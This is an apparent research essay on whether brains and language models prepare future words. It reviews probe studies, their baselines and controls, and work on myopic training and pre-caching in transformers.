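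A decoder trained on activity 100 to 150 milliseconds after the cue appeared stopped working after about 200 milliseconds. The activity still carried information about the cue, since decoders trained on later moments could identify it well into the delay. By 400 to 450 milliseconds the code had become stable, and a decoder trained then kept working during the delay. But no decoder trained on activity from the cue or delay period could identify the target once it appeared.

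Stokes and colleagues describe the delay pattern as orthogonal to the patterns for both cue and target. A linear decoder's score is a weighted sum w · r, where r lists the cells' firing rates and w the weights. If the rates on two kinds of trial differ by d, the scores differ by w · d, which is zero when w and d are orthogonal. Suppose that during the cue one cell fires 10 times a second on the first kind of trial and 4 on the second, while another fires 6 times a second on both. A decoder trained on this activity uses only the first cell. If during the delay the first cell fires 5 times a second on both kinds of trial, and the second fires 8 times on one kind and 2 on the other, the decoder gives both kinds the same score, even though their firing rates differ as much as they did during the cue.

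So a decoder trained at one moment can miss information that is still present later in a different form. Delay activity that doesn't match the target can still be useful, because the monkeys needed to know which cue they had seen to recognise the target. Stokes and colleagues suggest that the cue briefly alters the connections between cells, so that the network responds differently to the next picture. This would prepare the network for the target even if it contained nothing resembling the target.

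### The case for prediction in listeners

Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) reported in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* that listeners' brains predict upcoming words. Nine people with epilepsy, who had electrodes on or in their brains, listened to a 30-minute podcast. The researchers represented each word by an embedding, a list of numbers that partly captures its meaning or use. GloVe, an older method, gives a word the same embedding wherever it occurs, while GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, gives it a different hidden state in each context.

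The analysis used encoding models, which estimate brain activity from words, whereas decoders do the reverse. For each electrode and each moment relative to a word's onset, the researchers fitted a linear regression to estimate brain activity from the word's embedding. They correlated the estimates with the recorded activity for words they had left out of the fitting. Across 160 electrodes, estimates from GloVe embeddings were better than chance as early as 800 milliseconds before the word. Estimates from GPT-2 embeddings were better than chance up to 4 seconds before, which is less surprising because a GPT-2 hidden state also contains information about the preceding words.

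Neighbouring words are related, and Goldstein and colleagues tried to rule this out as the explanation for the early effect. They removed the previous word's information from each GloVe embedding. They also gave each word a random list of numbers as its embedding, so that related words no longer had related embeddings, and dropped word pairs that occurred more than once. The early effect remained after these controls.

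Their best argument came from cases where GPT-2 guessed wrong. After "our story begins deep in the", its top guess was "ocean", but the next word was "rainforest". Across such cases, brain activity before the next word began matched the guessed word, and activity afterwards matched the word people heard. Although these cases resemble error trials in a maze, they may not separate prediction from a record of earlier words, because GPT-2 computed "ocean" from those earlier words and "ocean" may well have more in common with them than "rainforest" does. Activity in a brain that only recorded the earlier words could then also match "ocean" better. Running the same comparison on the podcast's audio, which contains no predictions, would test this.

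### How neighbouring words can imitate prediction

Let x₀ be one number from the embedding of the current word, x₋₁ the same number for the previous word, and y₋₁ the brain activity while the person hears the previous word. Suppose that this activity depends only on the previous word, apart from unrelated noise. With linear relations, the correlations multiply:

corr(x₀, y₋₁) = corr(x₀, x₋₁) × corr(x₋₁, y₋₁)

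If neighbouring words correlate at 0.4, and each word correlates with its own brain activity at 0.2, the current word will correlate with the earlier activity at 0.08. The regression uses "Holmes" to infer the preceding word, "Sherlock", and through it the brain activity that "Sherlock" produced. Antonello (2026), in *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, calls this the "mirage" pathway.

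In *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* (2026), Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues tested whether the mirage could produce the published results. They first reproduced the early effect with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Their main recordings came from three people who each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories, of which 85,719 words were analysed. The early effect was stronger for predictable words, by 17%, 25% and 46% in the three listeners, which is consistent with the prediction account.

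The researchers then repeated the analysis, replacing the brain data with either the embedding of the word being spoken at each moment or the sound of the speech, described by its energy in eight frequency bands and its overall loudness. Although neither a fixed word embedding nor the sound of speech can make predictions, an upcoming word's embedding "predicted" both before the word's onset, and did so better for predictable words.

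A second set of recordings, from 27 people, makes the mirage explanation more plausible. They heard computer-generated speech designed to reduce acoustic cues between neighbouring sounds. The advantage for predictable words was missing from both the soundtrack and the brain recordings. Having less data per person could explain why it was missing from the brain recordings, but less easily why it was missing from both.

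Schönmann and colleagues also showed why the earlier controls are insufficient. One of them, residualisation, uses regression to estimate each embedding from the previous word's embedding and keeps only the remainder. After this step, an embedding no longer predicted the previous embedding, but it still predicted the earlier sound. This is because "Holmes" can still be identified from the remainder and still tends to follow "Sherlock", so a new regression can be fitted to predict the sound of "Sherlock". Removing repeated word pairs also did not eliminate the effect in the soundtrack or in Goldstein and colleagues' podcast.

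*Mapping Whisper Representations to Human ECoG Responses with Interpretable Time-Resolved Neural Encoding* (2026) reports a simpler case, using OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper. The model's input included the 200 milliseconds of sound before each word, and its representations predicted brain activity recorded before the word began. This early peak in prediction disappeared when the researchers removed those 200 milliseconds from the input.

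One reviewer asked Schönmann and colleagues whether picking up on dependencies between words is simply prediction. They answered that a spectrogram, a picture of sound frequencies over time, contains those dependencies but makes no predictions. This answers the objection to the method, but it doesn't show that the brain makes no predictions either. Another reviewer asked whether any pre-activation remains once the dependencies are removed, and Schönmann and colleagues replied that this kind of analysis cannot settle the question.

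### The early code and the later one

Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, applied temporal generalisation to the same question, using the Sherlock Holmes recordings (80,472 words) and the podcast recordings (4,708 words). The two critiques share an author and much of their data, so their reproductions of the early effect are not independent.

Azizpour and colleagues found the effect up to a second before a word's onset. It remained largely unchanged when they removed the influence of the eight previous words from each embedding, and it shrank only slightly when they dropped repeated word pairs. They concluded that correlations between neighbouring embeddings could not explain it. That conclusion is too strong, because the same kind of correction leaves an early effect in the soundtrack, which cannot predict words.

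Their grid is more informative. They trained an encoding model on activity about 300 milliseconds after a word's onset, when the embedding matched the activity best, and tested it on earlier activity. The model predicted that activity only in the last 400 milliseconds or so before the onset. For the rest of the early period, the embedding still predicted the activity, but with different weights.

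The researchers next removed from the early activity whatever they could predict from the later activity. The small overlap disappeared, but most of the early effect remained. The disappearance is weak evidence against pre-activation, because this step would also remove a real pre-activated code. The remaining effect is more informative, because it means that most of the early effect did not depend on a code shared with the later response.

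eLife published the 2026 version of *Reassessing prediction in the brain* with its reviews, and the journal's editors called the evidence "incomplete". One reviewer defended the prediction reading, arguing that a brain might represent an expected word in an abstract or compressed form, or as a set of probabilities, and convert this into a different code when the word arrives. Stokes and colleagues' results in monkeys show that a useful delay code can look nothing like the response to the target. Azizpour and colleagues accepted that the grid rules out only early use of the same code that appears after the word arrives.

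They pointed to a second analysis as evidence against other codes for the next word. If the brain represents the next word in any form that a linear model can use, adding that word's embedding to the current word's should improve the estimate of activity at the current word's onset. It improved the estimate only from about 250 milliseconds after onset, roughly when people heard the next word. Adding the previous word's embedding improved the estimate from onset.

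This analysis may be too blunt to detect a weak prediction. When two sets of predictors are uncorrelated, their squared correlations with the activity add up. If the current word alone reached 0.10 and the next word alone 0.03, both together would reach only

√(0.10² + 0.03²) ≈ 0.104

Another reviewer noted that the study largely lacked significance tests and noise estimates, which readers would need to distinguish a gain of 0.004 from no gain.

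*The Road Not Taken* adds evidence for the prediction reading. In recordings from spontaneous conversation, activity before a word matched several words that a language model had ranked as likely, including ones nobody said. An average of the top candidates matched better than any single candidate, as it would if listeners were weighing several options. But the candidates all come from the preceding words, and an average of many candidates may simply summarise those words better. The encoding models fitted to listening also worked for speaking, when the person is preparing a word, although a shared record of the conversation could contribute to this.

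Carefully built sentences can avoid some of these problems. Azizpour and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which brain activity just before a highly predictable noun indicated whether the noun named something animate. The one-second gap before the noun in those experiments may have encouraged people to guess deliberately.

### Applying the comparison to hidden states

Any probe that reads later tokens from a language model's hidden state could give the same false sign of preparation, including Future Lens, which was built for this. Removing the previous token's information from the probe's targets will not solve the problem, for the same reason residualisation failed on the soundtrack. A researcher needs to train the same kind of probe on a passive record of the text and measure how well it predicts the later tokens.

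Schönmann and colleagues propose a similar baseline for the brain, counting early activity as evidence of prediction only if it reveals more about the next word than the stimulus does. This test makes sense only if it compares what a chosen decoder can extract from each. No language model could pass it on total information, because a hidden state cannot contain more information about the coming text than the text so far does. A listener hearing a story for the first time faces the same limit. The baseline must also include everything heard or read so far. Otherwise, a brain or model could beat a baseline made from the last second of sound just by remembering earlier words.

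The same code can also appear before and after a word without the model having prepared that word. *No evidence of neural feature-specific pre-activation* re-examined a study in which decoders seemed to detect an expected tone before it sounded. In the predictable sequences, the most likely next tone was also close in pitch to the previous one, so a lingering response to the previous tone was enough to produce this result. A probe could give a similar false positive with "fright" and "night", since a feature for "-ight" would be active on both.

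A better test would use two words that both fit the rhyme. A researcher could train a probe to tell "night" from "light" just after the model has read one of them, then test it at the line break of couplets that will end in one or the other. The sound of "fright" can't distinguish the two endings, but the first line's topic might, so both endings should follow similar first lines. The researcher should also train a second probe on the hidden state just before the model writes the word, because the model may encode a word it is about to write differently from one it has just read. Both probes should be tested at several layers, since the encoding can change between layers as well as between tokens.

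If neither probe works at the line break, the model could still hold its choice there in another form and convert it later. Antonello calls for causal experiments to supplement the correlations in brain research. In a language model, researchers can run such an experiment by patching the activity at the line break and checking whether the model's output changes from "night" to "light".

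## Probes for future text and the baselines they must beat

A probe's accuracy at predicting upcoming words means little by itself. If one token in twenty is a comma, a probe that always guesses a comma is right 5% of the time without using the hidden state. Researchers therefore compare probes with baselines, which are predictors that lack some of the information the probe has. The hardest baseline to beat is a predictor given the same text as the model, and several well-known studies left it out.

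### From hidden states to a score

Ma and Rui ran a plain version of the procedure before they turned to couplets. They took 1,200 passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text, had a model continue each one by greedy decoding, and saved the hidden states. For each layer and distance k, they fitted a separate linear probe on 1,000 of the passages to predict the token k positions later from the hidden state at each position. They tested the probes on the other 200 passages and counted a prediction as correct if the true token was among the probe's top five.

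Accuracy fell steadily as k grew. Eight tokens ahead, the probes for all three models did no better than a baseline that used only how often each token occurs. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports a similar decline for models that were reasoning step by step. Top-5 accuracy was above 50% for the next two tokens and lower after that.

Careless choices of layer and data split can inflate a probe's score. If a researcher tries forty layers and reports the one that does best on the test set, the choice partly reflects luck, so *Why2Speak* (2026) picks each layer using only the training data. Neighbouring positions in a story have similar hidden states and similar future text, so if some are in the training set and others in the test set, the probe can score well just by recognising the story.

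### Word counts and Future Lens

A word-frequency baseline corrects for the accuracy a probe can get by guessing common words. An n-gram baseline also corrects for what can be predicted from the last few tokens. The simplest kind, a bigram model, counts which token follows which, so it gives "York" a high probability after "New".

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) compared a bigram model with several ways of predicting later tokens from one hidden state of GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J's next token is "New", and the researchers tested whether they could already predict "York" from the state at "in". They trained linear probes to predict later tokens from the state alone. They also transplanted the state into an unrelated prompt and let GPT-J continue generating text. This worked best when they replaced the unrelated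 prompt with ten artificial tokens, trained to make GPT-J produce the later words from the transplanted state.

This trained prompt predicted the token after next with more than 48% accuracy, against 20.1% for the bigram model. It worked best on states from the middle layers, whereas the immediate next token was easiest to read from the last layer. The middle layers therefore seem to hold information about later tokens that the last layer has partly lost.

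The 48% is less impressive than it looks. The researchers tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which are probably easier than average. In the transplant runs, GPT-J also received the tokens in between, so it would already have "New" when predicting "York", for example. A linear probe was given only the hidden state, from the layer where the trained prompt did best. Its accuracy was 22% to 29% for every type of token except numbers, where it was lower, and this was only a small lead over counting word pairs.

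Even a large lead over a bigram model would prove little, because a bigram model uses only one token of context and the test passages had an average of 535. Pal and colleagues also found that the trained prompt was right 26% of the time when GPT-J was less than 30% confident in its next token, and 95% of the time when GPT-J was more than 90% confident. We would expect this pattern if much of the score came from stock phrases and other passages where the earlier text determines the next several tokens.

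### Untrained models and random labels

*Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (2025), a study of text genre, uses a different baseline. It trains probes on Mistral-7B and again on a copy with entirely random parameters. The copy has the same architecture and receives the same words, and its final state still identifies the prompt, by Nikolaou and colleagues' proof. If a probe does better on the trained model, training has made the answer easier to read. But training also makes facts about earlier text easier to read, including the sound of "fright", so this baseline can't show whether a probe has detected a rhyme the model just read or one it will write.

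Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worried that the probe itself might be doing the work. Their probes read parts of speech from ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels at random, the same label wherever the word occurred, and trained the probes again. ELMo can't have encoded labels that the researchers had just made up, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The researchers define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

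linear probe: 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0

neural network with 1,000 hidden units: 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the neural network could have memorised nearly everything. Cutting it to 10 hidden units lowered accuracy by a tenth of a point and raised selectivity to 16.6.

A control task would show that a probe can predict 14 in a model counting by twos without detecting any preparation for it. The task gives every number a random partner, such as 91 for 6, which the probe must learn to predict. As long as the test numbers also occurred in training, the probe will learn the partners as perfectly as it learned the real future numbers, so its selectivity, the difference in accuracy between the real task and the control, is zero.

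Pimentel and colleagues object that control tasks are unlike language. The word "love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but a control task always gives it the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorising. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy drops substantially when the probes are applied to an untrained model. The control score therefore depends on the hidden states as well as the probe, which makes it risky to compare selectivity between models.

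The random labels also have to preserve any shortcut the probe could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict success from states at various positions in a model's reasoning. Success rates vary by position, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. The control shuffles the true labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes the link between questions and their outcomes. The score is AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure. All 50 probes beat the control, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

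The same method would work for couplets. A researcher could collect many couplets whose first line ends in "fright" and shuffle the final words of the second lines among them. A probe trained on these shuffled labels can learn only that "night" is a common ending after "fright". If a probe trained on the true labels does better, it is using information in the state that differs between one "fright" line and another.

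### A rival that has read the same text

The probe could still be picking up only the topic of the first line, so it must also beat a predictor trained on all the text up to the same position. That predictor takes the text as numbers, such as weighted word counts or an embedding from a separate model.

In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for stories. They asked four open models, with 24 to 32 billion parameters each, to "Write a long story", and kept 500 stories from each. Another AI model marked 23,355 main events and labelled each as a change within a character, between characters, in the story's world, or some combination. Linear probes used the hidden state at the end of each event to predict the labels of the next event and later ones. The baselines were linear probes that instead used an embedding of the story up to exactly the same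 point in the text. Each story's examples were all in either the training data or the test data.

The table gives average precision for the next event. This score is 1 when a probe ranks every event with a given label above every event without it.

| Model | Score of hidden-state probe | Lead over label frequencies | Lead over better text rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.701 | 0.229 | 0.090 |
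| Qwen | 0.643 | 0.213 | 0.041 |
| Gemma | 0.754 | 0.282 | 0.081 |
| Mistral | 0.656 | 0.190 | 0.081 |

Look-ahead extended at least four events in every model, and nine in Gemma, when the only baseline was label frequencies. It extended only one event when the baselines were text embeddings. From the second event on, no model's hidden states predicted significantly better than both embeddings, so most of the apparent look-ahead came from the predictability of stories.

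The lead for the next event might shrink too if the rival were a better reader, since Jung and colleagues tested particular embeddings and not everything the text contains. The comparison can also be unfair to the hidden state, which may hold one useful thing that the embedding lacks while being worse at everything else. Hewitt and colleagues designed conditional probing for this case. One probe receives the baseline B joined to the hidden state h, and another receives B joined to zeros. The result is the difference in their performance:

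Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0])

Conditional probing measures the information a state adds to the baseline, without subtracting for baseline information the state lacks. For part-of-speech information in ELMo's second layer, for instance, the gain over plain word embeddings was 0.16 bits by simple subtraction and 0.20 bits by conditional probing.

The model's own output probabilities provide another baseline, and they take little compute to obtain. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) describes a probe for whether a model is sensitive to shortcuts in physics problems. The probe beat weighted word counts by 0.11 AUROC, which would have looked like a clear success if that had been the only baseline. But it beat a predictor that used only the model's uncertainty about its output by just 0.033, and with 135 families of problems, the 95% interval for that gap ran from −0.074 to +0.141, which includes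 zero.

A text baseline must also be given all the text the model has processed by the time the model is probed. *Why2Speak* probes for a model's decision to intervene or stay silent. Its probes beat a classifier based on word counts from the prompt, modestly before the model reasons and by much more afterwards. *Why2Speak* attributes the difference to decision information that forms during the reasoning. But by then the model's input also includes its own reasoning, which may state the decision, while the word-count classifier still uses only the prompt.

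A similar doubt applies to *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026), in which models generate random samples one after another. Future tokens became much easier to predict from the hidden states as a model's own output accumulated, until the probes explained nearly 80% of the variance for a Llama model and almost all of it for a Qwen model. The study suggests that the models increasingly stick to a plan, but a longer list of earlier samples would also improve predictions made from the text alone.

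### Paragraphs decoded before the model writes them

*Parascopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) moved from single tokens to whole paragraphs. It defined a model as planning at a given scale if content at that scale can be decoded from its activations before the model writes it. It mainly studied Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, which wrote about a million texts on request.

The researchers saved the hidden states from all layers at the break between two paragraphs and tried to recover the next paragraph in two ways. First, they copied the states into a fresh run of the model, prompted with only a paragraph break, and let it write. Second, they trained a linear map from the states to an embedding of the next paragraph, and a separate decoder turned that embedding into text.

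Each text's score measures how similar its meaning is to the paragraph the model actually wrote. Text from a blank prompt scored 0.20, text from the copied states 0.43, and text from the linear map 0.55. Adding the first five tokens of the real paragraph to the blank prompt raised its score to 0.50, so the states at the break were roughly as useful for predicting the next paragraph as its first five tokens.

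The decoded texts recovered topic more often than detail. An AI judge found that 76% of the texts from the linear map were at least in a related field, but only 3% shared details with some supporting facts. Texts from the copied states matched less often on topic (43%) and more often on detail (15%). The researchers also tried to decode an outline of the whole document from the start of the response. Just over half of those outlines matched the subject at least moderately, and 24% shared at least minimal detail.

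The baselines don't include a linear map from the earlier text, which would matter a good deal here because the requests to the model gave a title and the topics to cover. Anyone who had read the request could guess what the next paragraph would be about. When the model wrote the paragraph again from the full earlier text, it scored 0.82. The earlier text therefore determined much more of the paragraph than either method recovered, although extracting that information took the whole model.

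The same difficulty affects the test of which layers matter. Pochinkov and colleagues asked a model for a paragraph on cleaning a house, followed by one on either polycystic kidney disease or monster trucks. They mixed layers from the two runs at the paragraph break and found that layers 60% to 80% of the way through the model most influenced the second paragraph's topic. This is causal evidence that the states at the break can carry the topic into a fresh run. But the prompt had already named the disease or the trucks, so the states may hold only a retrieved instruction and no further plan.

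Their timing results also have another explanation. In Gemma 2 9B, with 20 pairs of topics, text generated from states copied before the break scarcely resembled the second topic (0.12). The resemblance rose to 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. The researchers take this as evidence that the model plans just in time. But a state copied from the middle of a paragraph will mostly make the fresh run continue that paragraph, so the second topic might not appear in the text even if the state already contained it.

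### Measuring the horizon in bits

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, tried to do without probes. They set out to measure the mutual information between the hidden states that a model computes for its prompt and the last-layer state from which it later chooses a given token. Estimating this directly for hundreds of thousands of numbers is hopeless, so they compressed the states first. One neural network learned to replace each set of states with a single code from a short list, and a second network learned to rebuild the states from the code. With 256 codes for the prompt and 64 for the later state, the rest is counting how often each pair of codes occurs together:

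I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

The codes discard much of the information, so the researchers compare values only within one experiment, as fractions of the largest value. In a test on artificial data with known mutual information, the codes correctly ranked stronger and weaker dependence.

They trained small GPT-style models on two tasks. The first used an artificial grammar that produces strings of 16 to 67 symbols. The prompt's codes carried the most information about the first symbol the model wrote, and only about a fifth as much about the symbol ten places later. In the second task, the prompt listed the connections of a graph in random order, and the model had to write a route from node 1 to node 2. The information stayed high along the route. On short routes, the prompt's codes carried more information about the second intermediate node than about the first, as they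 might if the model worked backwards from the goal.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues conclude that the planning horizon depends on the task. The contrast may come more from the tasks than from the models. A grammar allows many continuations, so the prompt gives little information about symbols far ahead, while a graph prompt contains every connection needed to work out the whole route. Since a hidden state can't carry more information about the future than the text does, the two curves may largely reflect how much of the later text each prompt determines.

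In a further experiment, every graph had two correct routes and a decoy of the same length that started at node 1 but never reached node 2. The prompt listed the connections of all three, so a mere record of it would hold no more information about one route than another. Yet in models trained in the usual way, the prompt's codes carried 7.6 times as much information about the correct route the model did not take as about the decoy. On longer graphs the ratio was 1.45. The model had apparently computed something about which routes reach node 2 before it wrote any nodes, although marking the neighbours of node 2 would account for part of this. Because the information covers a route the model did not take, it is better evidence that the model had identified the correct routes than that it had chosen one.

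For comparison, the researchers trained ordinary probes on the grammar task, using a larger model and all of its hidden states for the prompt. The probes gave no stable signal. Token probes were clearly better than chance only for the next token, and probes for later hidden states had nearly the same error at every distance. The researchers attribute this to the large number of inputs, which is about 590,000 for a 24-token prompt with 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per state.

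They also argue that a probe's error says more about how variable the target is than about shared information. A version of their example in whole numbers shows why. Let X be any number from 1 to 10 with equal probability. Let Y₁ always be 0, and let Y₂ equal X half the time and 0 otherwise. A probe that sees X predicts Y₁ perfectly, although the two share no information, and it often gets Y₂ wrong, although X and Y₂ share

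½ log₂ 10 ≈ 1.66 bits

This is a good argument against quoting raw error, but comparing the probe with a baseline solves the problem. A predictor that ignores X is also perfect on Y₁, so the probe has no lead there. On Y₂, the best probe beats that predictor by exactly 1.66 bits in average log loss. The codes also have a weakness, because the network that produces them keeps whatever helps to rebuild the hidden states, which may not be what matters for later tokens.

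### The animal in the story

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) concluded from probes that models plan part of their response as soon as they have read the prompt, one of the boldest claims based on this method. They saved the hidden states at the end of a prompt, before the model had written anything, and trained small neural networks to predict six properties of the response: its length, the number of reasoning steps, the animal in a story, the final answer to a multiple-choice question, whether a multiple-choice answer would be correct, and whether the model's verdict on a statement would match the facts. In eight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the predicted lengths and step counts correlated with the true ones, and the probes for the other four properties beat random guessing. The probes also worked, though less well, on datasets they had not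 been trained on.

Random guessing is a very weak baseline because any competent reader can predict some responses from the prompt alone. Some questions call for long answers, and others have one obviously right option. Dong and colleagues report one result that may be harder to explain this way. When they asked the models to estimate their own response lengths, the estimates were much worse than the probe's, and those from models without instruction training had almost no correlation with the true lengths. The hidden states therefore contain information missing from the models' own estimates, though it may still be about the kind of prompt.

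They also found that accuracy is high at the start of a response, falls in the middle and recovers towards the end. They interpret this as an overall plan, then local writing, then a clearer view of the goal. But they applied their existing probes at each new position. Stokes and colleagues found in recordings from monkeys that a decoder trained early in the trial failed later, although the information was still there in another form. The dip in the middle of a response could have the same cause.

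Hanna and Ameisen retested the animal task. They took 1,000 opening sentences from TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and asked models to add one sentence introducing a new animal. They kept the stories with the four most common animals, usually more than 600 stories, and trained a probe to predict the animal from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. They scored the probe by F1, which combines the share of its guesses that are right with the share of true cases it finds. In Llama-3 8B, one of the models from the original study, F1 was 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer except the first. Guessing would give about 0.25 if the four animals were equally common. The probes reached nearly 0.6 in two of the Qwen3 models and stayed below 0.5 in the others.

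For the intervention, the researchers paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal. They ran the first prompt but replaced the state at its last token, in all layers, with the state from the second. Everything a probe could have read at that position now came from the second prompt. The model's first new token therefore had to be the same as the second prompt's, and later tokens could attend back to the replaced state.

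The second prompt's animal appeared in under 10% of cases in every model tested. The original animal usually stayed, changing to any other in under 30% of cases. Some of the matches may be accidental, because a forced first word can push a story towards a different animal without conveying any choice of animal.

So whatever the probe reads at the end of the prompt mostly doesn't determine which animal the model writes. The model may still have chosen one. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that several features may contribute to the choice, in which case an experimenter would have to change all of them. The swap left the rest of the first prompt unchanged, and later tokens could attend to it. For example, if the opening sentence mentions a pond, the model might represent "duck" at the word "pond" as well as at the last token, and the swap would not change the representation at "pond".

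This reply leaves open the possibility of a plan, but it weakens the original evidence. If the copy that affects the output is at "pond", the probe at the last token has been reading a copy the model doesn't rely on. Swapping the states at every position of the prompt wouldn't settle the matter either, because that amounts to giving the model the other prompt, and the other animal would then appear whether or not the model had planned it. A better experiment would change only what distinguishes "duck" from "fox", at every position, and leave the rest of each state alone. Hanna and Ameisen mention suitable methods, such as reflecting a state across a probe's boundary between two answers, but they chose the simpler swap.

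They have a second reason to doubt that the models plan here. In one continuation, "a small, curious fox darted into the garage", nearly any small animal would fit. Their definition of latent planning requires that the choice of a later word shape the words leading up to it, and nothing suggests that this happened, even if the model had settled on the fox early.

### Is decodability a reasonable minimum?

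Pochinkov and colleagues defend decodability as a test that anyone can run without first deciding what counts as planning inside a network. It applies to any property a researcher can label. Dong and colleagues suggest using predicted response lengths to allocate computing power, and early signs of a wrong answer to decide when to stop a response or look something up. For these uses, a prediction only has to be accurate enough, whatever makes it work. Probes are also a sensible way to choose where to try interventions, which take more time and resources.

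But decodability is much too generous as a definition of planning. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a model that always writes the same token would pass with a perfect score. Pochinkov and colleagues themselves concede that a powerful probe may use correlations in the data to infer a plan that isn't there, and that a failed probe doesn't rule out a plan in a form it can't read.

A better minimum would be for the probe to outperform a baseline given the same text. Probes on the model that repeats one token and the model that counts by twos would fail this test. A probe for the sound of "fright" might still pass, because a simple baseline may not capture that sound, but the word "look-ahead" describes such a result without suggesting that the model has a goal.

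Two models whose probes beat the baselines can still differ in what the decoded information does. Jung and colleagues took the direction their probe used to predict changes between characters and added it to the hidden state at every token of a new story. In OLMo, the share of such changes rose or fell as intended at the two highest strengths, though the writing got somewhat worse. A smaller trial in Gemma, where the next event was about as easy to decode, found no comparable control. The OLMo result doesn't establish that the model plans the next event, because adding the direction at every token can change what sort of story it writes without any state having settled that event in advance.

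## Whether training shaped a representation for now or for later

Probes examine a finished model, so they can't show why its hidden states contain what they do. Studying how the model was trained can provide evidence about that. Suppose the hidden state at the line break after "fright" encodes the sound "-ight". Training may have produced this encoding because it lowers the model's error on a word eight tokens later, or only because it helps predict the next token. In the first case, the encoding would be preparation, at least in a weak sense.

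### How a later error changes an earlier computation

During ordinary training, a model reads text that already exists and predicts each token from the ones before it. Its loss at position i is ℓ_i = −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The gradient lists how fast the total loss changes as each weight increases. Each training step moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

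The token after the line break is "and". When the model later predicts "night", attention reads keys and values from the line break. If a clearer record of the sound there would have made "night" more probable, the gradient of the loss on "night" changes the weights that computed the state at the line break. The essay *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023) made this argument using the example of "The Eiffel Tower". Models start to retrieve facts such as the tower's location as soon as they read the name, although the next word is almost certainly "is".

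To separate the two influences, imagine that each position i has its own copy θ_i of the weights. Apart from a constant for averaging, the gradient is then

∇ℓ = Σ_i [ ∇_{θ_i} ℓ_i + Σ_{j>i} ∇_{θ_i} ℓ_j ]

The first term inside the brackets comes from the position's own prediction and the second from all later predictions. Losses at earlier positions contribute nothing, because each position attends only to itself and the positions before it. Monea and colleagues call the two terms "prediction" and "state", and built an architecture that sends them largely through separate hidden states.

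A made-up example with one weight, w, shows how the terms interact. The weight sets how strongly the model stores the sound of "fright" at the line break. Storing it takes up room that the model could use to predict "and", so the loss on "and" is 0.1w². The loss on "night" is (1 − w)². At w = 0, the gradient is 0 for the loss on "and" and −2 for the loss on "night", so training raises w. It settles near 0.91, where the total loss is about 0.09. Without the gradient from "night", w would stay at 0 and the total loss would be 1.

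In this example, the model gives up a little accuracy now for much more later. This tradeoff is necessary only because the model's capacity is limited. With enough capacity, it could store the sound without losing accuracy on "and".

Wu and colleagues measured both parts of the gradient in the open model Pythia-410M and found that the own-position part was larger throughout training. This difference in size alone doesn't show which part shaped the model more, because large gradients in opposite directions can cancel over many steps, while small, consistent ones add up.

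The training signal from later tokens rewards hidden states that help predict those tokens. It doesn't reward the model for choosing a word that would make the rest of the text easier to predict, because the training text continues the same way whatever the model predicts.

### Blocking the signal from later tokens

A hidden state can help with predictions at later positions through pre-caching, where the model computes something specifically for them, or through breadcrumbs, where what it computes to predict the next token happens to help them too.

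Myopic training removes the reward for pre-caching. The model runs as usual, and every position can still attend to earlier ones, but the researcher blocks the gradient from each loss to the hidden states at earlier positions. Later positions can still learn to use the information in those states, but earlier positions never learn to store information for them. Wu and colleagues suggest that myopic training might also make models safer or easier to interpret.

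In symbols, weights θ̃ are myopic if

θ̃ ∈ arg min_θ Σ_i ℓ_i(θ̃, …, θ̃, θ)

The last argument of ℓ_i stands for the weights at the current position, and the others for the weights at earlier positions. The condition means that, given the earlier hidden states that θ̃ produces, no other weights would predict the next token better on average over positions. The myopia gap is the lowest total loss that a myopic model can reach minus the lowest that any model with the same architecture can reach. If the gap is small, breadcrumbs are enough for good predictions.

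Wu and colleagues prove that myopic training arrives at such weights when the loss is shaped like a single bowl and meets some other conditions. Real networks' losses don't have that shape, so measured gaps are estimates.

The gap can also be small when an ordinary model devotes much of its capacity to preparation. A myopic model predicts the current token better because it uses no capacity to prepare for later ones, but it predicts later tokens worse because earlier positions prepared nothing for them. If it gains 0.50 from the first effect and loses 0.55 from the second, the gap is only 0.05. Wu and colleagues therefore also estimate the local myopia bonus. They freeze an ordinary model and train another model to predict only the next token, using the frozen model's hidden states for all earlier positions. The new model's advantage shows how much accuracy the ordinary one gives up at each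 position to help later ones.

### A sine that is useless until later

To check that transformers can learn to pre-cache at all, Wu and colleagues designed a task that makes it very useful. At each position n, the model receives a random number x_n and a signal telling it which of two answers to give:

with probability p: y_n = sin(10x_{n−1}) + sin(10x_{n−2}) + … + sin(10x_{n−10})

otherwise: y_n = x_n

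Neither possible answer at position n depends on sin(10x_n), but any of the next ten answers might. A two-layer model could compute sin(10x_n) in its first layer at every position, then use its second layer to collect the ten previous sines and add them. Without the stored sines, it would have to collect ten raw numbers and compute all ten sines in one layer, which is much harder for a small network.

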